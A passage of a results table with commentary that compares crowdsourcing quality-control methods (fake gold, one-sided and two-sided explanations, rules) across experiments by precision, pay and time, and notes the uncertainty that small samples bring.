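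| Fake gold, Experiment 2 | 30% (23) | 11 | Not published | $8.74 | 3.3 |
| Fake gold, Experiment 4 | 24% (98) | 59 | Just over 1 hour | $1.69 | 4.2 |
| One-sided explanation, Experiment 2 | 87% (15) | 21 | Not published | $4.70 | 1.15 |
| One-sided explanation, Experiment 3 | 73% (11) | 11 | Not published | $8.84 | 1.4 |
| Two-sided explanation, Experiment 3 | 45% (37) | 24 | Not published | $4.25 | 2.2 |
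| Rules, Experiment 4 | 41% (102) | 470 | About 22 hours | $0.21 | 2.4 |

The precision column is based on small samples, especially for one-sided explanation, which makes the columns for yield, pay and expert checks uncertain too. With 11 permissions, the 95% interval for precision in Experiment 3 runs from 43% to 90%. From that uncertainty alone, the pay per correct permission could be anywhere from about $7 to $15. The figures for rules come from more permissions but only seven workers, and each completion time comes from a single run.
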